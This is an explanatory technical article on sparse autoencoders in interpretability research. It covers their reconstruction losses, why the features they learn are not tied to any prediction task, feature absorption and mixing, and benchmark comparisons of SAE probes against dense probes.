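# Why unsupervised sparse autoencoder features are not conditioned on the prediction task

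## What does a sparse autoencoder learn, and where could a prediction task enter?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal numbers of a larger neural network. It rewrites each set of those numbers as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list. People can often name what an entry represents, such as Arabic text or citations in scientific papers. The method became popular in language-model research starting in 2023, and researchers have since tried it on vision and biology models.

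Many people who use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would like to use the entries to explain a prediction, such as why a model expects a patient to die in hospital or why one headline draws more clicks than another. Standard SAE training doesn't include such a prediction. It only adjusts the SAE to rebuild the larger network's numbers from few entries, so those entries may or may not have anything to do with deaths or clicks.

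### Activations, neurons and superposition

Each layer of a neural network produces a vector of numbers, called the activation, for each input, or for each token (a word or piece of a word) in a language model. Each coordinate of that vector is roughly one neuron.

Some neurons come close to representing a single concept, meaning a property of the input that a person can describe, but many do not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

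The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more properties than it has dimensions by giving each property its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap a little. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed the effect in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using tiny networks with two dimensions for five input properties. When the properties were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones and dropped the other three. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The overlap causes interference, since a readout for one property also picks up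 a little of the properties whose directions overlap with it. This interference matters little if the properties rarely occur together.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest counterexample, in which two neurons store one property each and the whole arrangement is then rotated by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both properties, but the two directions are still at right angles, so they do not overlap. Bricken and colleagues found another counterexample, with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive properties that each call for a different next word. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one property and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours a polysemantic neuron even without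 superposition.

Either way, single neurons are a poor unit for interpreting a network, and directions look more promising. We can use an SAE to find directions without knowing in advance what they represent.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Write x for one activation. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, the SAE performs two operations:

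$$z_i = \max\big(0,\; e_i \cdot (x - c) + a_i\big) \quad \text{for each feature } i$$

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

The encoder (first line) subtracts a learned constant c from the activation, multiplies the result by a set of learned weights $e_i$, adds another learned constant $a_i$, and sets any negative result to zero (ReLU). The resulting numbers $z_i$ make up the code, z. The decoder (second line) multiplies each coordinate of the code by its own direction $d_i$, sums the results, and adds c back to get the reconstruction, $\hat{x}$. A feature, which many papers call a latent, is one coordinate of the code together with its decoder direction. The decoder directions together form the dictionary.

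The code is usually much longer than the activation. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons, and Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 16 million features for GPT-4.

Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small, averaged over a large collection of activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, the sum of squared differences between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the code's coordinates. The setting λ controls the tradeoff between them, so a larger λ gives a code with more zeros and a worse reconstruction. Some pressure toward sparsity is necessary because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can otherwise reconstruct its input perfectly while spreading every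 activation over a mix of uninterpretable features.

The L1 penalty has a side effect, which is that it pulls all active features towards zero, including those that the reconstruction needs at full strength. The TopK variant avoids this by dropping the penalty and fixing the number of active features directly:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(e_1 \cdot (x - c),\; \dots,\; e_n \cdot (x - c)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$$

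TopK keeps the k largest coordinates and sets the rest to zero. The idea comes from *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2014), which trained on small images, including handwritten digits. Their procedure computes the code, keeps the k largest values, measures the squared reconstruction error, and updates the weights of only those k features. Gao and colleagues added an auxiliary term, also based on reconstruction, that revives features that have stopped firing by training them on whatever the active features failed to reconstruct.

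The two losses contain only the activation x, its reconstruction, the code, and a constant or two. They include no label and nothing from the layers after x, so the network's prediction does not enter either loss. Bricken and colleagues point out that their training ignores a feature's effect on the model's output, which left them free to use those effects later to check the features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) counts it as an advantage that the method needs only unlabelled activations. The larger network also stays frozen throughout, as *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) notes in its summary of the standard recipe, so SAE training cannot push the network towards a task.

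Reconstruction with few active features is a proxy for finding meaningful directions. Low reconstruction error is not the real goal, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. They observe that an infinitely wide dictionary with a single active feature per input could reconstruct everything perfectly and have no interesting structure. Researchers can compute the proxy without knowing which directions will turn out to matter.

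### One headline from activation to description

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) lists features from an SAE trained on news headlines. One stands for protest or dissent and is activated by the headline "Sometimes Silence Is The Best Form Of Protest". The steps are easy to follow with invented numbers in two dimensions.

Suppose the network turns this headline into the activation (1.5, 2.2), and the dictionary has three directions: A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder and all constants are zero. The encoder computes 1.5 for A, 2.2 for B, and 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 2.2 = 2.66 for C. TopK with k = 1 keeps only the largest value, so the code is (0, 0, 2.66). The decoder multiplies C by 2.66 to get the reconstruction (1.596, 2.128).

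The reconstruction error is (−0.096, 0.072), with a squared size of 0.0144. The activation's squared size is 7.09, so the SAE has rebuilt nearly all of it from one number. During training, 0.0144 would be this headline's entire contribution to the loss, and it would be the same however many people clicked on the headline.

So far C is only a direction. To find out what it stands for, researchers run many texts through the network and the SAE and collect the ones on which the feature is most active. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) calls this strategy MaxAct. There are thousands of features, too many for people to read all the examples, so researchers usually give a language model texts with high values of the feature and texts with low values, and ask it to name what the first group has in common. They can then test the description by having a language model mark which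 texts in a set contain the named concept and comparing the marks with the feature's actual values.

A description can pass such a test and still be too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "active on the word stop" scored well under an earlier method because it covers every case in which the feature fires, but it also covers many in which the feature doesn't fire.

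Researchers can also describe a feature by comparing its decoder direction with the vectors that the language model uses to produce words. For one feature in the survey by Shu and colleagues, the top-activating text is about starch and cooking, and the closest output words include "food", "foods" and "products". Both kinds of description come after training, when the feature is already fixed.

The headline SAE also has features for economic inequality, "how to" headlines and cats. A second SAE in the same list, trained on speeches in the US Congress, has one feature for tax cuts for the wealthy and another for people named Katie or Kathryn. Some of these features may well predict clicks or party membership, but the SAEs learned all of them, the name feature as much as the tax feature, because they helped reconstruct activations.

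### The outcome and the model output

"The prediction task" can refer to either the outcome or the model output. The outcome is the external quantity, such as whether a patient died or how many readers clicked. The model output is what the network itself predicts. These can differ, since a hospital model may predict death for a patient who recovers. They differ more in an ordinary language model, where the model output is a set of probabilities for the next token and the outcome, such as clicks, may be something the network never had to predict.

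In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues show how the two targets lead to different explanations of the same case. They fitted a linear model to predict death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference as inputs and deliberately leaving out body mass index (BMI). They then explained the predictions with Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs. One version of the method follows the model's arithmetic and gives BMI zero importance, which is right because the model does not use it. Another version follows correlations in the data and gives BMI some importance, which is also defensible because BMI carries information about the inputs the model does use.

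Which version is better depends on who is asking. Someone refused a loan by a bank needs to know about the bank's model, even if that model is odd. A cancer researcher looking for genes that govern drug response cares about the disease more than any one fitted model.

People often mistake explanations of a model for facts about the data. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos et al., 2024) reviewed 181 business research papers that used Shapley values or a similar tool, and found this mistake in about 42.5% of them. SAEs are a different kind of tool, but their features are easy to misread in the same way.

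"Conditioned on the task" therefore needs two definitions, both of which take the network's activations as given.

An SAE is conditioned on the outcome if the outcome labels affect which features it learns. We can test this by keeping the activations, shuffling the labels among the inputs, and training again from the same random starting point. With either of the losses above, the second SAE will have exactly the same weights as the first.

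An SAE is conditioned on the model output if the features it learns depend on how the network's later layers use the activation. We can test this by keeping the activations the same and replacing the later layers. The standard SAE again learns the same features.

The features can still be related to the task. A feature for protest may track clicks very well if protest headlines happen to get clicked. Researchers can test this by fitting a probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts a label from the network's internal numbers. A dense probe uses the original activation, and an SAE probe uses the features. For each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, Gao and colleagues fitted a separate probe to each individual feature and kept the best one. The scores on GPT-4 improved as SAE training went on, although that training used no labels. So features can come to match properties that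 people care about, but the loss doesn't guarantee this for a particular outcome.

A common score for probes is the AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The mortality model of Chen and colleagues has an AUC of 0.772 on people it was not fitted to, so it gives a random person who died a higher risk than a random survivor about 77% of the time.

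### Five places where a task can enter

Between raw data and a finished explanation, there are five points at which someone can bring in a task:

1. The network's own training: a task at this point changes which information the activations carry, before there is any SAE.
2. The SAE's training data: using activations from the task's own inputs, such as headlines instead of general text, changes which variation the SAE has to rebuild.
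3. The SAE's loss: a term for the network's output (output-conditioned training) or for outcome labels (label-conditioned training) changes what counts as an error, and with it the directions that the SAE learns.
4. The selection of features afterwards: labels change which features of a finished dictionary the analyst keeps, while the dictionary stays as it was (post-hoc selection).
5. The classifier fitted on top: labels change how much weight each feature gets in a prediction, and leave the features themselves alone.

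Projects often combine several of these. The headline work that Peng and colleagues describe trains the SAE on headlines and then looks for features that predict engagement. The task therefore enters through the training data and the feature selection, but not through the loss.

Tuning can make a dictionary depend on labels that never appear in the loss. Makhzani and Frey trained their autoencoder on digits without labels, then fitted a classifier to the codes. They noticed that k = 100 gave small, local pen strokes that a simple classifier could not combine well, while k = 40 gave longer strokes that suited it better. An analyst who picks k by comparing classification scores is using the labels to choose between dictionaries.

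## Why can a good reconstruction miss what predicts the outcome?

How much a feature lowers the training loss depends on how often and how strongly it fires. In a simple case, we can calculate this reduction exactly without using the outcome.

### What a feature is worth to the loss

Suppose an activation is a sum of a few properties, each with its own direction of length 1, at right angles to the others. One property is present in a fraction p of the inputs, always at strength m. How much does the L1 loss fall if the SAE has a feature for this property?

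The right angles let us treat each direction separately. Without the feature, every input with the property adds m² to the squared error. With the feature, the encoder gives it some value z, and the input adds this instead:

$$(m - z)^2 + \lambda z$$

This is smallest at z = m − λ/2, where it equals λm − λ²/4. The saving is m² − λm + λ²/4, which is the same as (m − λ/2)². If m is below λ/2, the best z is zero and the feature saves nothing. Averaging over all inputs gives

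$$\text{value of the feature} = \begin{cases} p\,(m - \lambda/2)^2 & \text{if } m > \lambda/2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose λ = 0.5 and the inputs vary in two properties. The first is about formatting, such as whether the text is a bulleted list. It is present in 30% of inputs at strength 4, so its feature is worth 0.3 × 3.75² ≈ 4.219. The second is present exactly when the outcome occurs, in 1% of inputs, at strength 1. Its feature is worth 0.01 × 0.75² ≈ 0.0056, about 1/750 as much.

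If the SAE has room for only one of the two features, keeping the formatting feature gives a lower loss. The average squared norm of these activations is 0.3 × 16 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.81, and the outcome property contributes 0.01 of that, or about 0.2%, so dropping it barely changes the reconstruction score. But a classifier that had an AUC of 1 with the outcome feature has an AUC of 0.5 with only the formatting feature.

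A wider dictionary would fix this case, because 0.0056 is still positive. It would not help with an outcome property of strength 0.2, which is below λ/2, because a feature for that property is worth zero no matter how many features the SAE has.

The example assumes that the directions don't overlap, each property has a single fixed strength, and the encoder finds the best z for every input. It also assumes that the SAE's constants are zero, its one feature has to line up with one property or the other, and formatting is unrelated to the outcome. If strengths vary, we can average the saving over them and little else changes. Correlated properties would change the example more, as we discuss below.

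Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, ran a version of this experiment with learned constants. They trained an SAE with a single feature on two independent properties whose directions were at right angles. Both had strength 1, but one was present in 25% of inputs and the other in 20%. The feature matched the direction of the more frequent property and included none of the other. The decoder's constant included the less frequent property's direction at strength 0.2, its average over all inputs. This reduces the error a little, but the constant is the same for every input, so it can't be used to identify which inputs have the property.

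In real models too, how often a concept occurs can predict whether an SAE learns it. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites earlier work that found this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. An SAE may therefore miss rare causes of an outcome. A symptom that appears in one patient record in ten thousand may matter a great deal for predicting those patients' outcomes but have little effect on the average reconstruction error.

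### How TopK drops a weak feature

TopK has no sparsity penalty, so a feature reduces the reconstruction error by the full m² whenever it is among the k largest. When k stronger features fire, TopK sets its activation to zero, even though the dictionary has a direction for it.

Suppose the SAE from the example has both features and k = 1. On an input with both properties, formatting has strength 4 and the outcome property has strength 1, so TopK keeps only the formatting feature. Since formatting is present 30% of the time, the outcome feature is missing from 30% of the positive cases. Ranking inputs by the outcome feature alone gives an AUC of 0.85, because the 70% of positives where it fires rank above every negative and the other 30% tie with the negatives. An analyst reading the code for one of those tied positives would see only the formatting feature.

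Some SAEs use BatchTopK, which keeps the largest values across a whole batch of inputs, so one input can have more active features than another. A weak feature on one input can therefore be dropped because of stronger features on any input in the batch.

### The same problem in older statistics

Statisticians met this problem long before SAEs. Principal component analysis replaces a set of measured variables with uncorrelated combinations of them, ordered by variance. Principal component regression predicts a response from some of these components. By the early 1980s, several textbooks and articles recommended keeping the high-variance components and deleting the rest. Mosteller and Tukey, who gave this advice, thought that a response in nature was unlikely to depend mainly on the deleted components.

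Jolliffe (1982), in *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression*, gave four examples where the rule fails. The simplest is predicting the height of the cloud base from inputs that include the surface temperature and the dew point, the temperature at which the air would be saturated. These two usually rise and fall together, so their sum has a large variance and their difference a small one. But the difference measures humidity, which determines the height of the cloud base. In data from Cardiff Airport for 1966–73, with sea-surface temperature as a third input, the last principal component was roughly this difference. It held 0.4% of the variance but was easily the most important predictor.

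His other examples came from published work. In a chemical engineering dataset with nine variables, the eighth component mattered for the regression even though it accounted for only 0.06% of the variance. In a study that predicted the start of the monsoon from ten weather variables, the component with the least variance was the third most important predictor.

As λ goes to zero, the value of an SAE feature in our formula becomes p × m², the property's share of the average squared norm, which is nearly the quantity that principal component analysis ranks by. But an SAE usually has many more directions than the activation has dimensions, so it doesn't have to drop directions the way someone who keeps three principal components out of ten does.

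Jolliffe's examples show that variance does not guarantee relevance, but not that low-variance directions usually matter. In the two best-known earlier examples, only high-variance components had seemed important, although a later analysis of one of them contradicted this. Jolliffe suspected that exceptions were fairly common.

Researchers have also worried that ordinary autoencoders spend capacity on irrelevant variation. In *Training Auto-encoders Effectively via Eliminating Task-irrelevant Input Variables*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2016) used images of handwritten digits with random noise or pictures behind them, so an autoencoder had to reconstruct the background as well as the digit. They fitted a simple classifier to the labels, found which pixels it relied on, and trained the autoencoder on those pixels only. With one layer, test error fell from 11.85% to 9.92% on noisy backgrounds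 and from 14.82% to 13.58% on picture backgrounds. These weren't modern SAEs, and the researchers later fine-tuned the networks on labels in both conditions, so we can conclude only that the irrelevant pixels hurt accuracy in this setting.

### Less information, or the same information in another form

Information theory sets a limit on what any code can contain. Write Y for the outcome and I(Y; x) for the mutual information between the outcome and the activation, meaning how much knowing x reduces our uncertainty about Y. The encoder computes the code z from x and nothing else, so

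$$I(Y; z) \le I(Y; x)$$

The data processing inequality implies that an SAE's code can't contain more information about the outcome than the activation does. This holds for every SAE, including one trained with labels, because after training, the code still depends only on the activation.

The two sides of the inequality are equal when the activation contains no information about the outcome beyond what the code contains. Peng and colleagues overlook this when they explain why SAE probes do worse than dense probes at detecting known concepts. They argue that a reconstruction holds strictly less information about a token than the original activation, so there is less available for predicting a concept. But a reconstruction can lose information about the activation without losing any about the concept. In our example, an SAE that kept the outcome feature and dropped the formatting one would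 lose 99.8% of the squared norm but no information about the outcome. Peng and colleagues' explanation may still be right for many real SAEs, but we would need measurements to know, because it doesn't follow from the inequality alone.

A simple probe can do better on an SAE's code than on the original activation, even when the code contains no more information. Suppose one coordinate of an activation is 0 half the time, +1 a quarter of the time and −1 a quarter of the time, and the outcome occurs whenever it isn't 0. A linear probe on this coordinate has to rank +1 and −1 on opposite sides of 0, so it puts half of the positives above the negatives and half below, for an AUC of 0.5. An SAE can have one feature for the positive direction and another for the negative direction. A linear probe can then add the two features and reach an AUC of 1. This example is realistic, since Elhage and colleagues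 found opposite pairs like this in their tiny networks.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines usable information as how much a limited family of predictors, such as all linear probes, can learn about Y from X. An encrypted message is an extreme case, because it contains all of its text but most readers can't use it until someone decrypts it. Under this definition, computation can create usable information, and the data processing inequality no longer applies. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes the same effect more cautiously, saying that a derived feature only makes existing information easier to use, so the original inequality still holds. Both accounts are correct, because the first is about usable information and the second is about total information.

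A performance gap in either direction between an SAE probe and a dense probe doesn't prove that the SAE destroyed or added information. A very flexible classifier could use almost anything the code contains, but people who use SAE features for explanation usually want one or a few features that track the outcome, which is a much stricter requirement.

### Concepts that are split, absorbed or mixed

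A concept can be present in the code without having a feature of its own. The mildest case is splitting, where several narrower features share the concept. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for features that represent the first letter of a word in SAEs for Google's Gemma-2-2B. One SAE had two features for "L", one for lowercase and one for uppercase. Either feature alone misses many of the words that start with L, and a probe on both does much better. Testing features one at a time would therefore underestimate how well the code represents the letter.

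Absorption is harder to notice. In another of these SAEs, one feature seemed to represent "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines the share of its firings that are correct with the share of S-words it fires on). But it didn't fire on "short". A different feature, which fires on variants of "short", fired instead.

The researchers checked whether the "short" feature encoded the first letter in place of the main "starts with S" feature. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction a dense probe found for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main feature's similarity. But on the word "short" it fired about five times as strongly as the main feature does on typical S-words, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction. Setting it to zero had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After they removed the "starts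 with S" part of its direction, setting it to zero had little effect.

The sparsity penalty explains this. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have directions at right angles, each with strength 1. With separate features, reconstructing the word "short" takes two values of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A single feature halfway between them can reconstruct the same activation with one value of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are exact, so the loss is lower when the single feature activates and the general "starts with S" feature does not.

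Researchers isolated the cause of absorption in a toy experiment. They trained an SAE with four features on four properties whose directions were at right angles. When the properties occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When the researchers changed the data so that one property occurred only alongside another, the SAE absorbed the more general property into the more specific one. It recovered the other two properties, which were still independent, as cleanly as before. The researchers also found absorption in all of the hundreds of language model SAEs they tested, and changing the SAEs' size or sparsity didn't remove it.

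Suppose an outcome depends on whether a word starts with S. The general "starts with S" feature will look like a good predictor with some odd exceptions, such as "short", whose own feature has absorbed the letter. A probe with access to every feature can correct for "short" by also giving weight to its feature, but it needs labelled examples of "short" to learn that weight. It also needs examples of every other word whose feature has absorbed the letter, whereas a dense probe needs to learn only one direction.

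Mixing happens when a feature picks up parts of other properties that are correlated with it. In the hedging experiments with one feature, Chanin and colleagues changed the data so that the second property occurred only when the first did, in 20% of those cases. The feature no longer matched the first property cleanly, and was about a quarter as similar to the second property as to the first. When the two properties were negatively correlated, the feature picked up a negative amount of the second.

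When a sparse autoencoder has one feature for two correlated properties, the feature mixes them because reconstructing both imperfectly gives a lower error than reconstructing one perfectly. A stronger L1 penalty removed the mixing when the properties had a weak positive correlation. It made no difference when one property implied the other or when the two tended not to occur together.

Mixing also complicates the calculation at the start of this section. If the outcome property has no feature of its own but is correlated with a property that does, that property's feature may partly encode the outcome property too. In the toy experiment, the single feature fires about 25% more strongly when the second property is present, so the second property can still be detected from the feature's strength, and the AUC would be well above 0.5. In real activations, strengths vary for many other reasons,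 so the second property would be harder to detect. The feature's description would probably mention only the first property.

To measure mixing in language models, the researchers added 64 new features to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old features had contained parts of properties that the new features represented, the old decoder directions should shift along the new ones. They also trained the original SAE for the same extra time and subtracted the overlap that 64 random directions would give. The shift was much larger in narrow SAEs, especially those with 4,096 features or fewer, but it was above the random level in every SAE they tested, up to 65,536 features.

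Making the SAE wider reduces mixing, but absorption favors a narrower one. Chanin and colleagues saw in their toy model of absorption that a dictionary with enough room for both properties can still absorb one into the other.

### A wrong dictionary with a lower error

An SAE with a wide enough dictionary can still learn the wrong features if too few may be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built synthetic activations from 50 correlated properties whose directions were at right angles to each other, with 11 properties present on average. An SAE with 50 features recovered every property when it was allowed 11 active features on average, but when it was allowed only 5, every feature was a mixture of properties.

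They also built an SAE by hand from the 50 correct directions and allowed it 5 active features. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE, which had the wrong directions. Choosing the SAE with the lower reconstruction error would therefore mean choosing the wrong directions.

They prove a small version of the result. Take two properties at right angles, both of strength 1, and an SAE with two features that can use only one at a time. Suppose the first property occurs alone in 40% of inputs and together with the second in another 40%. If the features match the two properties exactly, the SAE rebuilds every input that has only the first property but loses one property whenever both occur, for an average squared error of 0.4. If we tilt the first feature halfway towards the second property, the SAE rebuilds the joint inputs perfectly and misses half of the squared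 norm of inputs with only the first property, which lowers the average error to 0.2. They also show that when the SAE has too few active features, the dictionary that matches the true properties isn't even a local minimum, so training that starts there will move away from it.

In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, probes on a few SAE features worked best when the SAE had around 200 active features per token, but many public SAEs have fewer than 100. The evidence for language models is indirect because nobody knows their correct dictionary, but the synthetic result is enough to rule out reconstruction error as a test of whether features are correct.

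### When can an SAE recover the true features?

A good reconstruction can miss what predicts the outcome because the same dictionary can rebuild an activation in more than one way. In the previous section's headline example, the directions were A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8), where C stood for protest. The activation (1.5, 2.2) equals both 1.5 × A + 2.2 × B and 0.2 × B + 2.5 × C. Both codes use two features and have zero error, but only the second includes protest. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves more generally that some dictionaries allow a second encoder, with the same limit on active features, that produces different codes with different features active. An L1 penalty would favour the code with C because its values add up to 2.7 rather than 3.7, regardless of whether protest drives clicks.

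Superposition can also cause a good reconstruction to miss properties of the input. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang et al., 2025) analyses SAEs that use the same weights to encode and decode. In one example, a network stores three properties in two dimensions, with the second and third in opposite directions. An input has these properties at strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The second and third mostly cancel, leaving the activation (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE produces the code (0.5, 0.2, 0). This code reconstructs the activation perfectly, but the second property appears in it at a fifth of its original strength and the third is missing.

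The SAE doesn't cause this loss. An input with strengths 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would give exactly the same activation, so a dense probe couldn't separate the two inputs either.

In Cui and colleagues' other example, three properties sit at 120 degrees to one another in a plane, with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The activation is about (0.17, 0.3), the code is (0.3, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is (0, 0.3), so the SAE has lost the first coordinate. They prove that recovery becomes exact when properties are so rare that two almost never occur together, which is a strong condition for ordinary text.

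*Complete or Sparse* (2026) gives a more favourable result for networks trained to predict labels. If the network has at least as many neurons as there are effective underlying variables, training determines those variables up to a linear transformation. If the variables are also sparse, and no small group of their directions is linearly dependent, sparse coding can recover them individually. With too few neurons, recovery generally fails. Even with enough neurons, the result only shows that the right code exists and that a suitable method could find it. A trained SAE can still learn a different code, as the synthetic experiments with 50 properties showed.

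### What is in the reconstruction error?

If an SAE leaves out whole directions, its errors should be predictable from the activation, unlike random noise. In our formatting example, the error is the part of the activation along the outcome direction, so a linear regression on the activation could predict it perfectly.

Engels and colleagues tested this on SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of about 247,000 activations and tested them on the rest. The regressions explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE. The size of the error was even easier to predict, with 70% to 95% of its variance explained for most SAEs, though less in the first and last few layers. Shrinkage explains only part of this predictability. The SAEs shrink activations by about 10%, which would make the error point in the same direction as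 the activation, but the predicted error had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activation.

This fits the idea that SAEs fail to learn some directions. The regressions used no outcome labels, so we can't tell from them whether a particular outcome depends on those directions. Testing that requires a probe on the prediction task.

The part of the error that a linear regression can't predict seems to differ in kind from the part it can. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part, and the results differed modestly. The SAE for the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the predictable part, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. But as the dictionary grew in middle-layer SAEs with a fixed number of active features, the predictable part shrank while the unpredictable part stayed about the same size. A better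 method for choosing the code reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% and left the unpredictable part almost unchanged.

Adding either part of the SAE error back to the reconstruction improved next-token prediction roughly in proportion to that part's size. Earlier work had suggested that SAE errors were unusually harmful, because they hurt next-token prediction more than random changes of the same size. Follow-up studies found that this gap disappears when the random change is the difference between two real activations.

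Larger SAEs also tend to have high reconstruction error on the same tokens as smaller ones. If those include the tokens that matter for an outcome, a larger SAE would reduce the average error but still reconstruct them worse than the rest.

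## How much predictive information do the features lose in practice?

Researchers usually measure the loss by fitting a dense probe and an SAE probe to the same labels and comparing their scores on new examples. The gap is the predictive performance an analyst loses by working with features. It also depends on how many features the SAE probe may use, how researchers combine a text's tokens, and how well each probe fits its data.

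### 113 tasks on Gemma

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) made the broadest comparison, using 113 yes-or-no classification datasets. The tasks include predicting whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a sentence is grammatical, and which sport an athlete plays. The researchers ran each text through Google's Gemma-2-9B and took the last token's activation at layer 20, where dense probes worked best.

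The dense probes used five methods: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The SAE probes used public SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million features. Each SAE probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between positive and negative training examples.

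Their main test, which they call the "quiver of arrows", measures whether SAE probes would help someone who already has the five dense methods. For each task, this person picks the method with the best AUC on validation data and records its AUC on separate test data. The person then chooses again with SAE probes included. With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe had the best validation AUC on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC.

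An extra option can lower the test score because a method sometimes does best on the validation data by chance. But the best SAE probe also had a lower average AUC than the best dense probe when the researchers compared them directly. They had used test scores to decide which SAEs and how many features to use, which should have helped the SAE probes slightly.

Kantamneni and Engels write in an Alignment Forum post about the paper that they had expected SAE probes to underperform when data was plentiful, because an SAE discards part of the activation. They hoped the features would make up for this where a dense probe is hard to fit.

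### Scarce data, wrong labels and changed inputs

A probe on 16 well-chosen features has to learn only 16 weights, compared with thousands for a dense probe, which should help when there are few examples. Kantamneni and colleagues varied the training set from 2 to 1,024 examples and, separately, the share of positives from 5% to 95%. Adding SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any setting. The researchers selected SAE probes in validation for up to 40 datasets, but with very small training sets many methods had perfect validation scores, and they broke ties in favour of the SAE.

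One likely reason for the missing advantage is that choosing the 16 features also requires labels. With ten examples and 131,000 features, many irrelevant features will differ between the two classes by chance.

The researchers also flipped up to half of the training labels at random. This corrupted the validation labels too, making them unreliable for choosing a method, so the researchers directly compared a single 128-feature SAE probe with dense logistic regression. The dense probe did better on average.

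In the last of the four conditions, covariate shift, probes were trained on ordinary inputs and tested on changed ones. The eight datasets included changes such as translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. SAE probes often performed worse than dense logistic regression.

In one task, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room". A single SAE feature had an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 on French translations, and it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. Its description, "mentions of living rooms or parlours", doesn't indicate that it fails in French. A feature that fires only on the English phrase can still help to reconstruct English text, so the SAE's loss doesn't require one feature to cover both languages.

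The researchers also tested whether the SAE probes were relying on irrelevant features. On three tasks, they had a language model rank the top eight features by relevance and removed the least relevant ones. This raised the AUC on the changed inputs by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, much less than the AUC had fallen when the inputs changed. Most of the failure therefore seems to come from relevant features that don't generalize to the changed inputs.

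Features learned without labels may have an advantage because they can't learn the labels' mistakes. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that one feature for ungrammatical text often fired on sentences that a standard grammar dataset labels as correct, such as "He will can go". They had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, and the vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. On those sentences, the single feature was more accurate than a probe on 128 features, which was much more accurate than the dense probe.

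This is less impressive than it sounds. All three had about the same accuracy on the full set of corrected labels, so the single feature must have done worse on the sentences whose labels were right. The dense probe could also find the bad labels, since most of the sentences that were labelled grammatical but that it most confidently classified as ungrammatical were in fact ungrammatical.

A probe can also solve some of the 113 tasks with shortcuts. One feature that seems to track text length has an AUC of about 0.99 on three news-topic tasks. Another fires mainly on full stops and has an AUC of 0.82 at telling AI-written text from human text, because the AI texts in that dataset end with a full stop more often. A small gap between the two probes on such a task shows only that the SAE kept the shortcut.

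### Combining the tokens of a text

A property may appear early in a text and leave little trace at the last token. Max-pooling can catch it by taking each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. This works well for SAE features because a feature is zero when it doesn't fire, so its maximum shows whether it fired anywhere. A single coordinate of the activations usually has no meaning of its own, so max-pooling works poorly on them.

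An Anthropic team had earlier reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed dense probes on one synthetic dataset about bioweapons when both used max-pooling. Kantamneni and colleagues tried to reproduce this on a random sample of their datasets. SAE probes on the last token beat last-token dense probes 2.2% of the time, and max-pooled SAE probes beat them 19.6% of the time. When the dense probes were also improved, by learning which tokens to attend to, the SAE win rate dropped to 8.7%.

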